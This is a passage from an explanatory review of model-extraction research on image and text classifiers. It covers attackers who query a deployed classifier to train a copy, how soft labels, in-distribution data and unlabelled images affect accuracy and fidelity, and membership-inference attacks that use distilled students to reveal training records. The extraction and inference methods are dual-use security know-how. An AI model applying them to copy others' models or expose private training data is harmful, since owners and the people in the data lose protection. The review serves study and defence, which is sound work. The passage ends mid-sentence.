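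An outsider usually meets both conditions for efficient distillation, because someone else has already trained the teacher and the outsider seldom has enough labelled data for ordinary training to do as well. With plenty of labelled data, ordinary training can do better, especially if the teacher is poor. Lanzillotta and colleagues tried general-purpose image models as teachers on six small datasets, retraining only the last layer of each model for the new task. Soft labels beat true labels on five of them, including a flower dataset of 1,020 images, where accuracy rose from 35.8% to 41.4%. The exception was the largest dataset, 75,750 photographs of food, where the student reached 81.8% with true labels and 75.1% with soft labels. The teacher itself was only 70.8% accurate on that dataset, so its soft labels were less useful than the true ones.

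## An attacker with part of the training set: the CIFAR-10 and MNLI experiments

Of all outsiders, an attacker who holds part of the teacher's training set is closest to the owner's position, and mainly lacks the rest of the data. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) treats ordinary distillation as the special case of extraction in which the attacker knows a great deal, including the training data. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) reports that early extraction methods used in-distribution queries, and that some assumed direct access to the training set.

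In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023; final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues examined what such an attacker gains. They found that extraction often does not save both the cost of collecting data and the cost of labelling it, although papers on extraction commonly claim or assume that it does. This is because the attacks implicitly depend on the attacker being able to draw inputs from the teacher's own distribution.

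### A tenth of the training set, and half of it

In the basic experiment, the teacher trains on a full dataset. The attacker holds a random share of the training inputs, queries the teacher only on those, and trains a student on the class probabilities it returns.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, and MNLI, which has about 393,000 pairs of English sentences. For each MNLI pair, a classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracies.

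| Dataset | Teacher | Student with a tenth of the inputs | Student with half of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54% | 79.21% | 92.09% |
| MNLI | 83.64% | 77.85% | 81.94% |

With half of the inputs, the student comes within 3.5 points of the teacher on CIFAR-10 and within 1.7 on MNLI. With a tenth, it is 16.3 points behind on CIFAR-10 but only 5.8 on MNLI. Dataset size may explain part of that difference, since a tenth of MNLI is about 13,000 examples per class, while a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 500.

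These figures alone don't show how much worse the student would have been without a teacher, so they aren't enough to confirm the theft's apparent success.

### Soft, hard and true labels

Shafran and colleagues trained students on soft labels, hard labels and true labels. Soft labels added about 4 points of accuracy when the student had little data, and the gain disappeared as the data grew. Even if the full 4 points applied at a tenth of CIFAR-10 (5,000 photographs), a student trained on the same photographs with their true labels would still reach about 75%, so most of the copy's accuracy comes from data the attacker already had.

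Hard labels add little for an attacker who already has the true labels, since a teacher mostly returns those same labels for its own training images.

The reason the benefit of the soft labels should fade is less clear. One likely explanation is that the student can learn which classes resemble each other from a large enough sample alone. Another is the teacher's confidence. Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 teachers typically gave almost no probability to the wrong classes even on test images, and a teacher is normally even more confident about images it trained on.

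Work by Lanzillotta and colleagues supports the CIFAR-10 result. Their student models also trained on part of the teacher's data, and they found a gain of similar size on CIFAR-10. It also shrank as the amount of data grew, though it didn't vanish completely.

### Changing the teacher hardly changes the student

If the teacher only supplies labels that the attacker could have had anyway, a better teacher shouldn't produce a better student. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) did not set out to test this in *Attackers Can Do Better*, but their experiments allow the comparison. They trained three CIFAR-10 teachers of different quality and attacked each using only hard labels. The teachers were a small network called SimpleNet and two larger ResNet-34 networks, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on ImageNet.

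The attacker queried the classifier with either CIFAR-10 training images or images from CINIC-10, a harder collection with the same ten classes. The table shows the students' accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. All the students were ResNet-18 networks that started from ImageNet weights.

| Queries | SimpleNet teacher (91.76% accurate) | ResNet-34 from scratch (93.61%) | ResNet-34 from ImageNet weights (97.14%) |
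|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 89.33% | 89.11% | 88.73% |
| 45,000 from CIFAR-10 | 95.28% | 95.29% | 95.39% |
| 5,000 from CINIC-10 | 79.60% | 82.19% | 83.81% |
| 45,000 from CINIC-10 | 87.59% | 89.43% | 91.44% |

When the queries came from the training set, the choice of teacher made almost no difference to the student's accuracy. The three teachers' accuracies span 5.4 points, but their students' span only 0.6 points with 5,000 queries and 0.1 with 45,000. With 5,000 queries, the least accurate teacher had the most accurate student. With 45,000, SimpleNet's student was 3.5 points more accurate than SimpleNet. One would expect this if all three teachers return nearly the true labels for their training images, because their students would then get almost the same training data.

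On CINIC-10 the better teachers did produce better students, by about 4 points from worst to best. There the teacher has to label photographs from outside its training set, and a more accurate teacher mislabels fewer of them. So, at least with hard labels, a student benefits from a more accurate teacher mainly through inputs the teacher did not train on, and an attacker who queries only the training set misses most of that benefit.

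Two other things the attacker may have make a bigger difference than the 4 points that Shafran and colleagues found for soft labels. The first is a public pretrained model. With a ResNet-34 trained from scratch as the teacher and 5,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the pretrained ResNet-18 student reached 89.11%, while a SimpleNet student without pretraining reached 72.28%. With 1,000 queries, they reached 82.31% and 50.41%. The different network designs explain some of the gap, but ImageNet pretraining probably explains most of it, since SimpleNet does well with the full dataset.

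The second is access to in-distribution data, which Shafran and colleagues found to matter more than other factors, including how the attacker chooses queries. The 2025 experiments support this. With the same teacher and 1,000 to 20,000 queries, students trained on CIFAR-10 images were 6 to 11 points more accurate than students trained on the same number of CINIC-10 images. Students trained on 5,000 images from the training set were about as accurate as those trained on 45,000 from CINIC-10. Better techniques for choosing or altering the queries added only 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-10.

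### Queries outside the training distribution

An attacker who holds half of the training set could also query the teacher with other images to try to make up for the missing half. Shafran and colleagues found that this adds little. The CIFAR-10 student was already within 3.5 points of its teacher, so it had little left to gain. The teacher's outputs on other images can still be informative, since Truong and colleagues got a good copy of a CIFAR-10 teacher using only queries from CIFAR-100. Here, though, those outputs probably mostly repeat what the student has already learned from half of the training set.

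Shafran and colleagues also built a modified teacher to distinguish what the attacker learns from in-distribution inputs from what it learns from other inputs. The modified teacher answers in-distribution inputs normally but gives plausible false answers to everything else. The false answers look like ordinary class probabilities, so an attacker can't discard them on sight.

An attacker who queries this teacher with photographs from the training set receives the usual answers, but one who has only unrelated photographs trains a student on answers that are wrong for the task. To tell which answers to trust, the second attacker would need to know which inputs belong to the teacher's distribution, which is close to already having in-distribution data. On this argument, the attacker's reliable information comes from in-distribution inputs, which the attacker has to supply.

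The modified teacher shows that a classifier's outputs on foreign inputs can be unrelated to the task it performs for its customers. In an ordinary classifier, training connects the two, so those outputs can still be informative. Hinton and colleagues' digit student learned to recognise most threes from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, and the students trained on CINIC-10 learned from photographs that their teachers had never processed. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what information an owner could withhold from attackers than of where attackers get their information now.

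Deploying such a teacher could also reduce accuracy for honest customers. Some of them send unusual inputs, and the system would give a false answer to any it mistook for foreign ones.

### The teacher as a labelling service

Shafran and colleagues conclude that, for an attacker who already has suitable inputs, the teacher is mainly a source of labels. They therefore compare the cost of its labels with the cost of labels from paid human annotators.

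The comparison is easy to write down. Let $d$ be the cost of obtaining one input, $h$ the price of a human label and $s$ the price of a query. Someone who trains a classifier honestly on $n$ inputs pays $n(d+h)$ for the data. An attacker who needs $m$ inputs for an equally good student pays $m(d+s)$. Assuming that training costs the same in both cases, the attacker saves

$$n(d+h)-m(d+s) = (n-m)\,d + nh - ms.$$

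If soft labels are no better than human ones, then $m=n$ and the saving shrinks to $n(h-s)$. The cost of collecting the data cancels, so the attacker saves only the difference between the price of a human label and the price of a query on each example. If the attacker's share of the training set came with its labels, as a public dataset does, the attacker saves nothing on labelling, and each query is an extra expense.

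For ordinary photographs, querying the classifier may save too little over human labeling to justify an attack. Suppose a human label costs 5 cents and a query a tenth of a cent. Labeling 25,000 photographs would cost \$1,250 by hand and \$25 by query. The attacker saves \$1,225 but still has to find the photographs, train the student and accept any legal risk of copying the service. These prices are illustrative, but $h$ would have to be much larger to change the conclusion.

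Later papers on extraction partly share this accounting. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* notes that attackers usually drop the true-label term from the loss to reduce labelling costs, which makes sense only if they hold unlabelled inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues, in their review of attacks on image classifiers, suggest estimating the cost of an attack's queries from the prices of existing services. They treat this estimate as a lower bound on the model's value and leave open how to price the model itself.

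### Tasks where soft labels replace data

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that $m=n$. This nearly holds on CIFAR-10 but fails badly on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training photographs spread over ten times as many classes. In the experiments by Lanzillotta and colleagues, a student trained on soft labels for a tenth of CIFAR-100 was 60.9% accurate. A student trained on true labels needed between a fifth and two fifths of the dataset to do as well.

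Linear interpolation between those two points gives roughly 16,000 photographs, so training on 5,000 photographs with soft labels matched training on about three times as many with true labels. The attacker avoids labelling 16,000 photographs and collecting 11,000 of them. Even if human labels were free, the attack would save $11{,}000\,d$, less the price of 5,000 queries. Human annotators who name one class per photograph can't provide that saving, because their labels don't reduce the number of photographs needed. The claim that the teacher is mainly a labelling service is therefore sound for CIFAR-10 but too strong for CIFAR-100.

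The number of classes may explain much of the difference. A tenth of CIFAR-100 contains only 50 photographs of each class, so the student has few examples for learning to tell a maple from an oak. The teacher also spreads probability over 99 wrong classes, and typically gives them a larger total than a CIFAR-10 teacher gives to its nine. MNLI has only three classes, so a soft label contains just two non-target probabilities, and even a small share of the dataset leaves the student with thousands of examples of each class.

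CIFAR-10 and MNLI are thus close to the worst datasets for finding a benefit from soft labels. Shafran and colleagues had a good reason to use CIFAR-10, because they were criticizing how the field evaluates attacks, and the field relies on it heavily. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 38 of 47 papers attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and only 8 attacked a CIFAR-100 one. All but two used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothes. Oliynyk and colleagues call for harder tasks, partly because attacks that succeed on easy tasks do not always work on harder ones. For example, one attack that queries with random noise copied MNIST classifiers but failed on CIFAR-10.

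How much probabilities help depends on the source of the queries as well as the task. Oliynyk and colleagues report that in every earlier paper they found comparing the two, students trained on probabilities did better than students trained on hard labels. Most of those papers worked without the teacher's own data, and some of the gaps are far larger than 4 points. With 100,000 unrelated images, Atli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 students reached 88.2% with probabilities and 53.6% with labels alone. The small gain that Shafran and colleagues measured is for an attacker with the best possible inputs and shouldn't be assumed for other attackers.

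### When labels are expensive

The cost argument also depends on cheap annotators, and while most people can recognise a truck, reading a chest X-ray takes a doctor. Shafran and colleagues make an exception for medical data. By the same formula, if labels cost \$5 each and queries still cost a tenth of a cent, the saving on 25,000 images rises from \$1,225 to almost \$125,000. The attacker still needs the images, though, and medical images are hard to get.

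Other labels depend on events, so nobody can buy them from annotators. A bank, for example, has to wait to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. Someone who had old loan applications but not their outcomes could query the bank's classifier and immediately get an estimate for each one. The estimates would include the classifier's mistakes, but better labels might not be available.

In both examples the teacher still only provides labels, but this service is valuable. The examples therefore limit the conclusion that extraction saves little money, but they don't contradict the account of what the attacker receives.

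Researchers disagree about how likely attackers are to have suitable inputs. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) assumes that they have none, because the owner keeps the training data confidential and similar data is rarely available online. Oliynyk and colleagues take nearly the opposite view for images, which they consider so widely accessible that an attacker could plausibly gather data for the same task. Both may be right about different classifiers. A classifier that recognises common objects may well have been trained partly on public photographs, while one that detects faults in a single manufacturer's turbines almost certainly was not. Shafran and colleagues' results apply most directly to classifiers trained partly on public data.

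### Attackers who are not trying to save money

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* distinguishes two motives for extraction, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working classifier, while an attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy to help prepare further attacks, such as finding inputs that the original misclassifies or reconstructing its private training data. Human labels can't replace the original's outputs for reconnaissance, because annotators don't know what mistakes that classifier makes.

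The training set is poorly suited to learning that. Oliynyk and colleagues measured how often students gave the same answers as their teachers on test images, separately for images the teacher got right and those it got wrong. Each student had the same design as its teacher and trained on hard labels for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Teacher and student design | Agreement where the teacher is right | Agreement where the teacher is wrong |
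|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, teacher from scratch | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, teacher from ImageNet weights | 98.18% | 51.40% |

Even the agreement on wrong answers may have little to do with the teacher's labels. Both ResNet-34 students started from ImageNet weights, and the one whose teacher also started from them matched a much larger share of its teacher's wrong answers. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that similar training leads to similar mistakes. The evidence for this is weak, because that teacher made fewer than half as many mistakes as the other, and the number of shared mistakes was nearly the same, about 147 and 135 on 10,000 test images. Their comparison lacks a student trained from the same starting weights on true labels, which would show how many mistakes the two networks share without any querying.

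They describe the teacher's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, since the copies of more accurate teachers agreed with them more often. The simple reason is that a student that always gave the true class would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right. The ResNet-34 trained from scratch was right on 93.61% of the test images, and its best student agreed with it on 93.50%. That student had learned the task very well but had picked up almost none of its teacher's peculiarities. High fidelity to an accurate teacher can therefore result mostly from high accuracy.

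When Oliynyk and colleagues altered images just enough to change a student's answer, the same images changed the teacher's answer in only 0% to 16% of cases. They attribute this to the very small alterations their method makes, and expect larger ones to work better. These students were trained only on hard labels, so the experiments don't show whether a soft-label student would share more of its teacher's mistakes.

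## An attacker with real images but few labels: ImageNet extraction and the exactness of copies

Images are often easier to collect than labels. An attacker with a million suitable images might be able to query the deployed classifier on only a tenth of them. Jagielski and colleagues studied how such an attacker can still use the rest. They also measured how exactly a student can reproduce its teacher, and found differences between the two even when the attacker knows nearly everything about how the owner trained the teacher.

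### Copying a classifier trained on a billion photographs

The teacher had 193 million parameters and was trained on a billion Instagram photographs that outsiders could not get. On test images from ImageNet's thousand classes, it ranked the true class first 84.2% of the time (top-1 accuracy) and among its five highest 97.2% of the time (top-5 accuracy). The attacker had ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs without their labels. The attacker queried the teacher with either all of these photographs or a tenth of them (about 130,000), then trained a network on the probabilities it returned, using a temperature of 1.5.

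Jagielski and colleagues counted the attack as a success only if the student beat an identical network trained on the same photographs with ImageNet's own labels.

To use the photographs that the teacher hadn't labelled, the attacker gave the student a second task, predicting rotations. The student gets a second output layer on top of the layers it already uses for classification. The attacker feeds in each photograph four times, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the second output has to name the angle. The attacker did the turning and so knows the right answer without a query. For $N$ photographs, training adds the loss

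$$L_R=\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{4}H\big(r_j,\,g(R_j(x_i))\big),$$

where $R_j(x_i)$ is photograph $x_i$ turned by the $j$th angle, $r_j$ is the label for that angle and $g$ gives the student's probabilities for the four angles. A network that can tell when a dog is upside down has to know something about heads and legs, and the classifier can use the same features.

The table gives top-5 accuracy followed by top-5 fidelity, which is presumably the share of images for which the teacher's top class is among the student's top five. The students were ResNets with 50 or 200 layers.

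| Training signal | 50 layers, a tenth of the labels | 200 layers, a tenth of the labels | 200 layers, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 81.86% / 82.95% | 83.50% / 84.96% | 93.70% / 95.11% |
| Teacher's probabilities | 82.71% / 84.18% | 84.81% / 86.36% | 94.26% / 96.24% |
| Teacher's five highest probabilities | 82.97% / 84.52% | 85.00% / 86.67% | 94.21% / 95.85% |
| ImageNet labels and rotation | 82.27% / 84.14% | 85.10% / 86.29% | not run |
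| Teacher's probabilities and rotation | 82.76% / 84.73% | 86.17% / 88.16% | not run |

With a tenth of the labels, the larger student was 1.3 points more accurate when trained on the teacher's probabilities than on ImageNet's labels. Adding rotation to ImageNet's labels raised its accuracy by 1.6 points, and using rotation with the teacher's probabilities raised it by 2.7 points over ImageNet's labels alone. The smaller student gained almost nothing from rotation once it had the teacher's probabilities. These gains are small compared with the 9.5 points the larger student gained from having all of the teacher's answers instead of a tenth of them. Rotation recovered only about a seventh of that difference.

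Hiding the 995 smallest of the thousand probabilities made no consistent difference, so any gain the student gets from the soft labels on ImageNet seems to come from the five largest. The comparison lacks a student trained on the teacher's top class alone, so it can't show how much of the 1.3 points comes from the non-target probabilities.

Jagielski and colleagues also report 64.5% accuracy for their best copy, compared with 62.5% for training on ImageNet labels with rotation and 61.2% for training on ImageNet labels alone. These seem to be top-1 figures for students trained with a tenth of the labels. If so, the copy met their definition of success but was still almost 20 points less accurate than its teacher.

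The gain from soft labels could probably be larger. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation improved ImageNet accuracy by up to about 15 points. Across their datasets, the gain peaked when the student had between 5% and 30% of the teacher's data. Their teacher and student had the same design, and they tuned the temperature separately for each dataset. They also found that higher temperatures helped most when data was scarce, so the low temperature of 1.5 used by Jagielski and colleagues may be one reason for their smaller gain, though they chose it by random search.

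### Guessing the missing labels

Unlabelled data helped far more on smaller images. Jagielski and colleagues trained teachers on SVHN (97.36% accurate) and CIFAR-10 (95.75%). The attacker had the same training images without labels and used a method called MixMatch.

In MixMatch, the student labels the remaining images itself. It classifies several randomly altered versions of each image and averages its predictions. It then sharpens the average using the temperature formula with a temperature below 1, and trains on the result as a soft label. MixMatch also blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions, which discourages abrupt changes in the student's predictions between similar inputs. The student also trains on the images the teacher labeled, which keeps its guesses from drifting.

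The table gives accuracy followed by fidelity. "Queried images only" is ordinary distillation on the images that the teacher labelled.

| Teacher and method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, queried images only | 79.25% / 79.48% | 89.47% / 89.87% | 94.25% / 94.71% |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82% / 96.38% | 96.87% / 97.45% | 97.07% / 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10, queried images only | 53.35% / 53.61% | 73.47% / 73.96% | 86.51% / 87.37% |
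| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98% / 88.79% | 90.63% / 91.39% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary distillation with 4,000 on both datasets. With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, the unlabelled images raised the student's accuracy by almost 35 percentage points.

Most of that success comes from the images. Jagielski and colleagues didn't run MixMatch with true labels or with the teacher's hard labels, so we can't tell from the table how much the probabilities added. The probabilities probably added little on CIFAR-10, because the queries came from the teacher's own training set.

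The result also gives an attacker less financial reason to steal the model, since 250 human labels would cost only \$12.50 at an illustrative 5 cents each.

### Why an attacker may want the teacher's mistakes

A thief is happy if the student corrects the teacher's errors, but Jagielski and Papernot (2020) point out in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* that an attacker preparing further attacks would prefer a copy that repeats them.

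Small alterations that fool such a copy are more likely to fool the original too. An attacker who wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data needs the copy to reproduce the original's confidence. With an exact copy, they could also inspect the internal layers for attributes the owner never meant the classifier to learn, such as personal characteristics of people in photographs.

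An attacker who alters images needs the copy to agree with the original on those altered images, while one testing whether particular records were in the training data needs agreement on ordinary data, including unusual cases. Fidelity on a standard test set is only a rough guide to either kind of agreement.

Accuracy alone also determines much of it, within limits that are easy to calculate. If the teacher has accuracy $a_T$ and the student $a_S$, both are right on at least $a_T+a_S-1$ of the inputs, and exactly one is right on at least $|a_T-a_S|$ of them. Therefore

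$$a_T+a_S-1\;\le\;\text{fidelity}\;\le\;1-|a_T-a_S|.$$

The CIFAR-10 student trained with 4,000 queries and MixMatch had a measured fidelity of 93.99%, near the middle of the possible range of 89.0% to 97.5%.

### Randomness in training

Jagielski and colleagues then asked how faithful a student could be if the attacker knew everything about the teacher's training. A network's initial weights and the order of its training examples are random. Graphics processors add a third source of variation because they may sum numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Thousands of training steps can amplify such a tiny difference.

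Jagielski and colleagues ran the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with a network that was about 90% accurate. They trained students on data labelled by the teacher. Some students also reused the teacher's initial weights, its order of examples, or both, and each setup had ten runs. They measured fidelity on test images, test images altered to fool the teacher, and random noise.

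| Inputs | Same weights and order | Same order only | Same weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Altered images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Matching both sources of randomness improved fidelity on test images by only 0.3 points. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the graphics processor. If two students trained on identical answers from the teacher classify an image differently, at most one of them can match the teacher, and the attacker needs another query to find out which. Fidelity is much lower on altered images, which matter most to an attacker who wants to fool the teacher.

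The disagreements are mostly on unusual images. Jagielski and colleagues used several measures to rank the test images by how typical they were of their class. With the two measures that best predicted agreement, nearly all of 90 trained models gave the same answer on roughly the most typical half of the images.

They concluded that even an attacker with the teacher's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still cites that figure as the highest reached with full knowledge of the training data and settings. Fidelity can be higher in other settings. The SVHN student in the MixMatch experiment reached 97.6% after 4,000 queries, because two accurate models rarely disagree on an easy task. Even on Fashion-MNIST, Jagielski and colleagues raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5% in a preliminary experiment by also matching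 the teacher's gradients, which describe how its output changes with each pixel. Commercial services don't normally reveal these gradients.

The limit comes from training, since the teacher's outputs can contain enough information for an almost exact copy. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with a different attack that involves no training. It searches for inputs at which a single hidden unit switches on or off, and calculates the unit's weights from how the logits change there. For handwritten-digit networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. For a network with 100,000 parameters, the copy disagreed on two. The attack took between about 150,000 and 1.2 million queries, needed logits in 64-bit precision and worked only on networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't threaten ordinary image classifiers.

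### Students that could match their teachers but don't

The Fashion-MNIST students might have disagreed with their teacher because they had too little data or because the network was too small. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tested these and other explanations on larger networks in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). They trained students only on soft labels, so true labels could not cause disagreement with the teacher.

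They first tested a case in which distillation works as hoped. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, with an accuracy of about 85%. The student had the same design and learned from the teacher's answers on 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough of the extra characters, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, which means it also copied most of the teacher's mistakes.

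The same approach failed on CIFAR-100. Stanton and colleagues used identical 56-layer ResNets as teacher and student, and enlarged the transfer set with synthetic pictures from an image generator. Agreement on test images rose as the set grew but stayed below 80%. The student had started out more accurate than its teacher, so its accuracy fell as it came to agree with the teacher more often. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so more accurate than the student, a larger transfer set improved both agreement and the student's accuracy.

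Stanton and colleagues then examined the possible causes. For comparison, a student trained on CIFAR-100 to match a five-network ensemble, using ordinary cropping and flipping at $T=4$, agreed with the ensemble on 84.5% of test images.

| Suspected cause | What they tried | Agreement on test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The student is too small | Doubling its depth | Rose by 2 to 3 points |
| The problem is specific to ResNets | VGG, another type of image network | At most 85% |
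| The dataset is too small or simple | ImageNet | 85.5% to 88.4% |
| The problem is specific to images | Film reviews, classified as positive or negative | 86.5% to 90.8% |
| The transfer set lacks variety | Rotated, recoloured, blended and synthetic images | At most 86% |
| The teacher has already trained on the transfer set | Fresh images | About 85% at best |

None of these changes came close to the 99% reached in the digit experiment. On ImageNet, a single teacher was 74.8% accurate and its student 75.3%, yet their predictions differed on 14.5% of the test images.

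The test with fresh images is especially relevant to attackers. Stanton and colleagues trained ensembles on half of CIFAR-100 and distilled them on that half, the other half or both. Students trained on the unfamiliar half were more faithful but less accurate than students trained on the teacher's own images, probably because they learned more of the teacher's mistakes from images it hadn't trained on. Students trained on both halves did best overall.

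Stanton and colleagues also checked whether agreement comes from copying at all. They distilled a second student in the same way from a separately trained teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed almost as much as the first teacher's own student did.

In the ImageNet experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, the larger network, trained on all 1.3 million photographs with only ImageNet's labels, agreed with the Instagram teacher on 95.1% of test images by the top-5 measure. Training on the teacher's answers raised agreement to 96.2%. Agreement rose about twice as much as accuracy did, so the student had picked up something particular to the teacher, but only about one percentage point of its agreement depended on having that teacher.

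### Why training misses the solution

A student that doesn't match its teacher on the inputs it trained on (the transfer set) is unlikely to match it on others. Stanton and colleagues found that many students didn't match their teachers even on the transfer set. On CIFAR-100, agreement on this set fell to 95% when they added 50,000 synthetic images, and to 60% when they combined rotation, flipping and colour changes.

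To find out why, they used a smaller network, a 20-layer ResNet, as both teacher and student. Perfect agreement was possible, because the student could have had the same weights as the teacher. After 300 passes through the transfer set, the teacher and student agreed on 79% of it, and after 5,000 passes, on 83%. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, made agreement worse.

They therefore started the student partway towards that solution, with weights

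$$\theta_S=\lambda\,\theta_T+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_R,$$

where $\theta_T$ is the trained teacher's weights, $\theta_R$ is a random starting point and $\lambda$ sets the mixture. With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training still ended in a worse solution that disagreed with the teacher. At 0.375, it suddenly found the teacher's solution, and agreement reached nearly 100%. An attacker can't use this trick, because anyone with the teacher's trained weights has no need to copy it. Starting from the weights the teacher had before training made no difference, with 77.1% agreement on test images compared with 77.2% from an unrelated start. This fits the Fashion-MNIST result, where knowing the initial weights alone didn't help either.

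Stanton and colleagues conclude that difficulty in optimisation is a key reason for low fidelity, but their own results suggest that it isn't the only one. With ordinary cropping and flipping, the 56-layer student matched its teacher, a five-network ensemble, almost perfectly on the transfer set, yet disagreed with it on 15.5% of test images. The transfer data didn't fully determine how the teacher would behave on other inputs. Stanton and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more varied inputs describe the teacher better but are harder for the student to fit. An attacker with a larger query budget faces the same trade-off.

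### Later work on the gap

Lanzillotta and colleagues re-examined fidelity using students that had only part of the teacher's data. Fidelity never reached 100%, but compared with students trained on the same inputs with true labels, the distilled students that gained the most accuracy also gained the most fidelity. They therefore revised the earlier conclusion and proposed that agreement with the teacher may drive the accuracy gain on small datasets, even though perfect agreement isn't necessary.

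Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. When distillation raises a weak student's accuracy by 25 points, as it did with a tenth of CIFAR-100, the student's agreement with a good teacher normally rises too. A second student distilled from an unrelated teacher would help distinguish agreement due to higher accuracy from agreement due to copying a particular teacher.

Their other evidence doesn't have this problem. They compared the networks' internal features by measuring whether teacher and student represent the same pairs of images as similar. On image tasks, distilled students had features much closer to the teacher's than students trained on true labels did, especially with little data, even though they learned only from the teacher's outputs. Distilled students that started from different random weights also resembled one another. In language models, the distilled student's features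 were often less like the teacher's than an ordinary student's were.

Replacing the soft labels with the teacher's hard labels reduced the accuracy gain, especially with small fractions of the data. An attacker who can get only a few answers from a service therefore loses the most if it stops returning probabilities.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation made language models more faithful to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that fidelity had a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with performance. It measured fidelity by how similar the student's written answers were to the teacher's, so the result isn't directly comparable with how often two classifiers choose the same class.

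### What a student inherits about individual training records

A student can differ from its teacher on a seventh of the test images and still reveal which records the teacher trained on. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tested the common belief that distillation protects the teacher's training data because the student has no direct access to it. They used membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular record.

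Their attack compares the target model with many substitutes that the attacker trains, half of them with the record in question and half without. For each substitute, the attacker notes the logit for the record's correct class and fits a normal distribution to each half. If the target model gives that logit the value $s$, the score is

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})},$$

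where the numerator is the probability density of $s$ among substitutes trained with the record and the denominator is its density among the others. A high score suggests that the record was in the training set. To attack a distilled student, the attacker trains substitute teachers with and without the record, distils each into a substitute student and compares the target with those.

On CIFAR-10, the teacher trained on 30,000 images and the student trained on the teacher's answers for 14,725 others, after near-duplicates were removed. Distillation reduced the attack's success on average, but not for every record. For the 5% of teacher images that distillation protected least, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. The corresponding figures for two tabular datasets, Purchase-100 and Texas-100, were 5 and 4 points.

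The information reaches the student through the teacher's outputs on other images. One of the teacher's training images was a red parrot labelled "bird". Training on it slightly raised the probability the teacher gave to "bird" for other pictures with similar reds. From the outputs on ten such pictures, two of which showed birds, the attack could determine with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the training set, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the evidence was in the "bird" logit, which was a non-target logit for the other eight pictures.

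The temperature experiments also suggest that the non-target probabilities reveal information about the teacher's training data. Lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 makes the teacher's answers almost hard labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of training-set members the attack found by a factor of about four, while the student's accuracy stayed at about 88%.

Somebody who has copied a service can therefore test records on the copy without submitting them to the service. The copy can't reveal more about those records than the teacher can, so the attacker benefits only by avoiding detection or query limits. The attack also makes strong assumptions. The attacker needs the records they want to test and data like the teacher's for training the substitutes. The version that relies only on the teacher's answers used 4,000 substitute models. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues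 present their results as an estimate of the worst case.

They describe the leak as strongest when the student's and teacher's data are similar, but this held for near-duplicate images and not for whole datasets. When they put the near-duplicates back into CIFAR-10, the attack became much better at identifying teacher images that had a close match in the transfer set. Yet a CIFAR-10 teacher leaked more through a transfer set of CIFAR-100 images than through one of CIFAR-10 images, although the two datasets share no classes. The teacher was less certain about the unfamiliar images, and its more even probabilities revealed more about its training data. The student trained on CIFAR-100 images was also less accurate, at about 85% instead of 88%.

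## An attacker with real photographs from another source: Knockoff Nets

An attacker may have no photographs from the teacher's source but can still download a million photographs of other things. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz tested whether these are enough to copy a classifier. Their attacker doesn't know the teacher's training data, its design or even the names of its classes. For example, an attacker who sends a picture to a bird classifier gets back 200 unlabelled probabilities.

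This attacker can't buy human labels instead, because a photograph of a refrigerator has no bird species for a person to identify. The teacher still assigns the photograph 200 class probabilities. The description of the teacher as a labelling service therefore doesn't apply here, though it fits an attacker who has part of the training set.

### Four teachers and four sources of queries

The attacker draws photographs at random from a large collection, sends them to the teacher and stores the probabilities. The attacker then trains the student to match those probabilities at temperature 1, with no true-label term in the loss. Orekondy and colleagues started the student from a ResNet-34 already trained on ImageNet classification, so it could recognise fur, wheels and feathers before the first query.

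The teachers were also ResNet-34 networks that started from ImageNet weights. Each learned one task:

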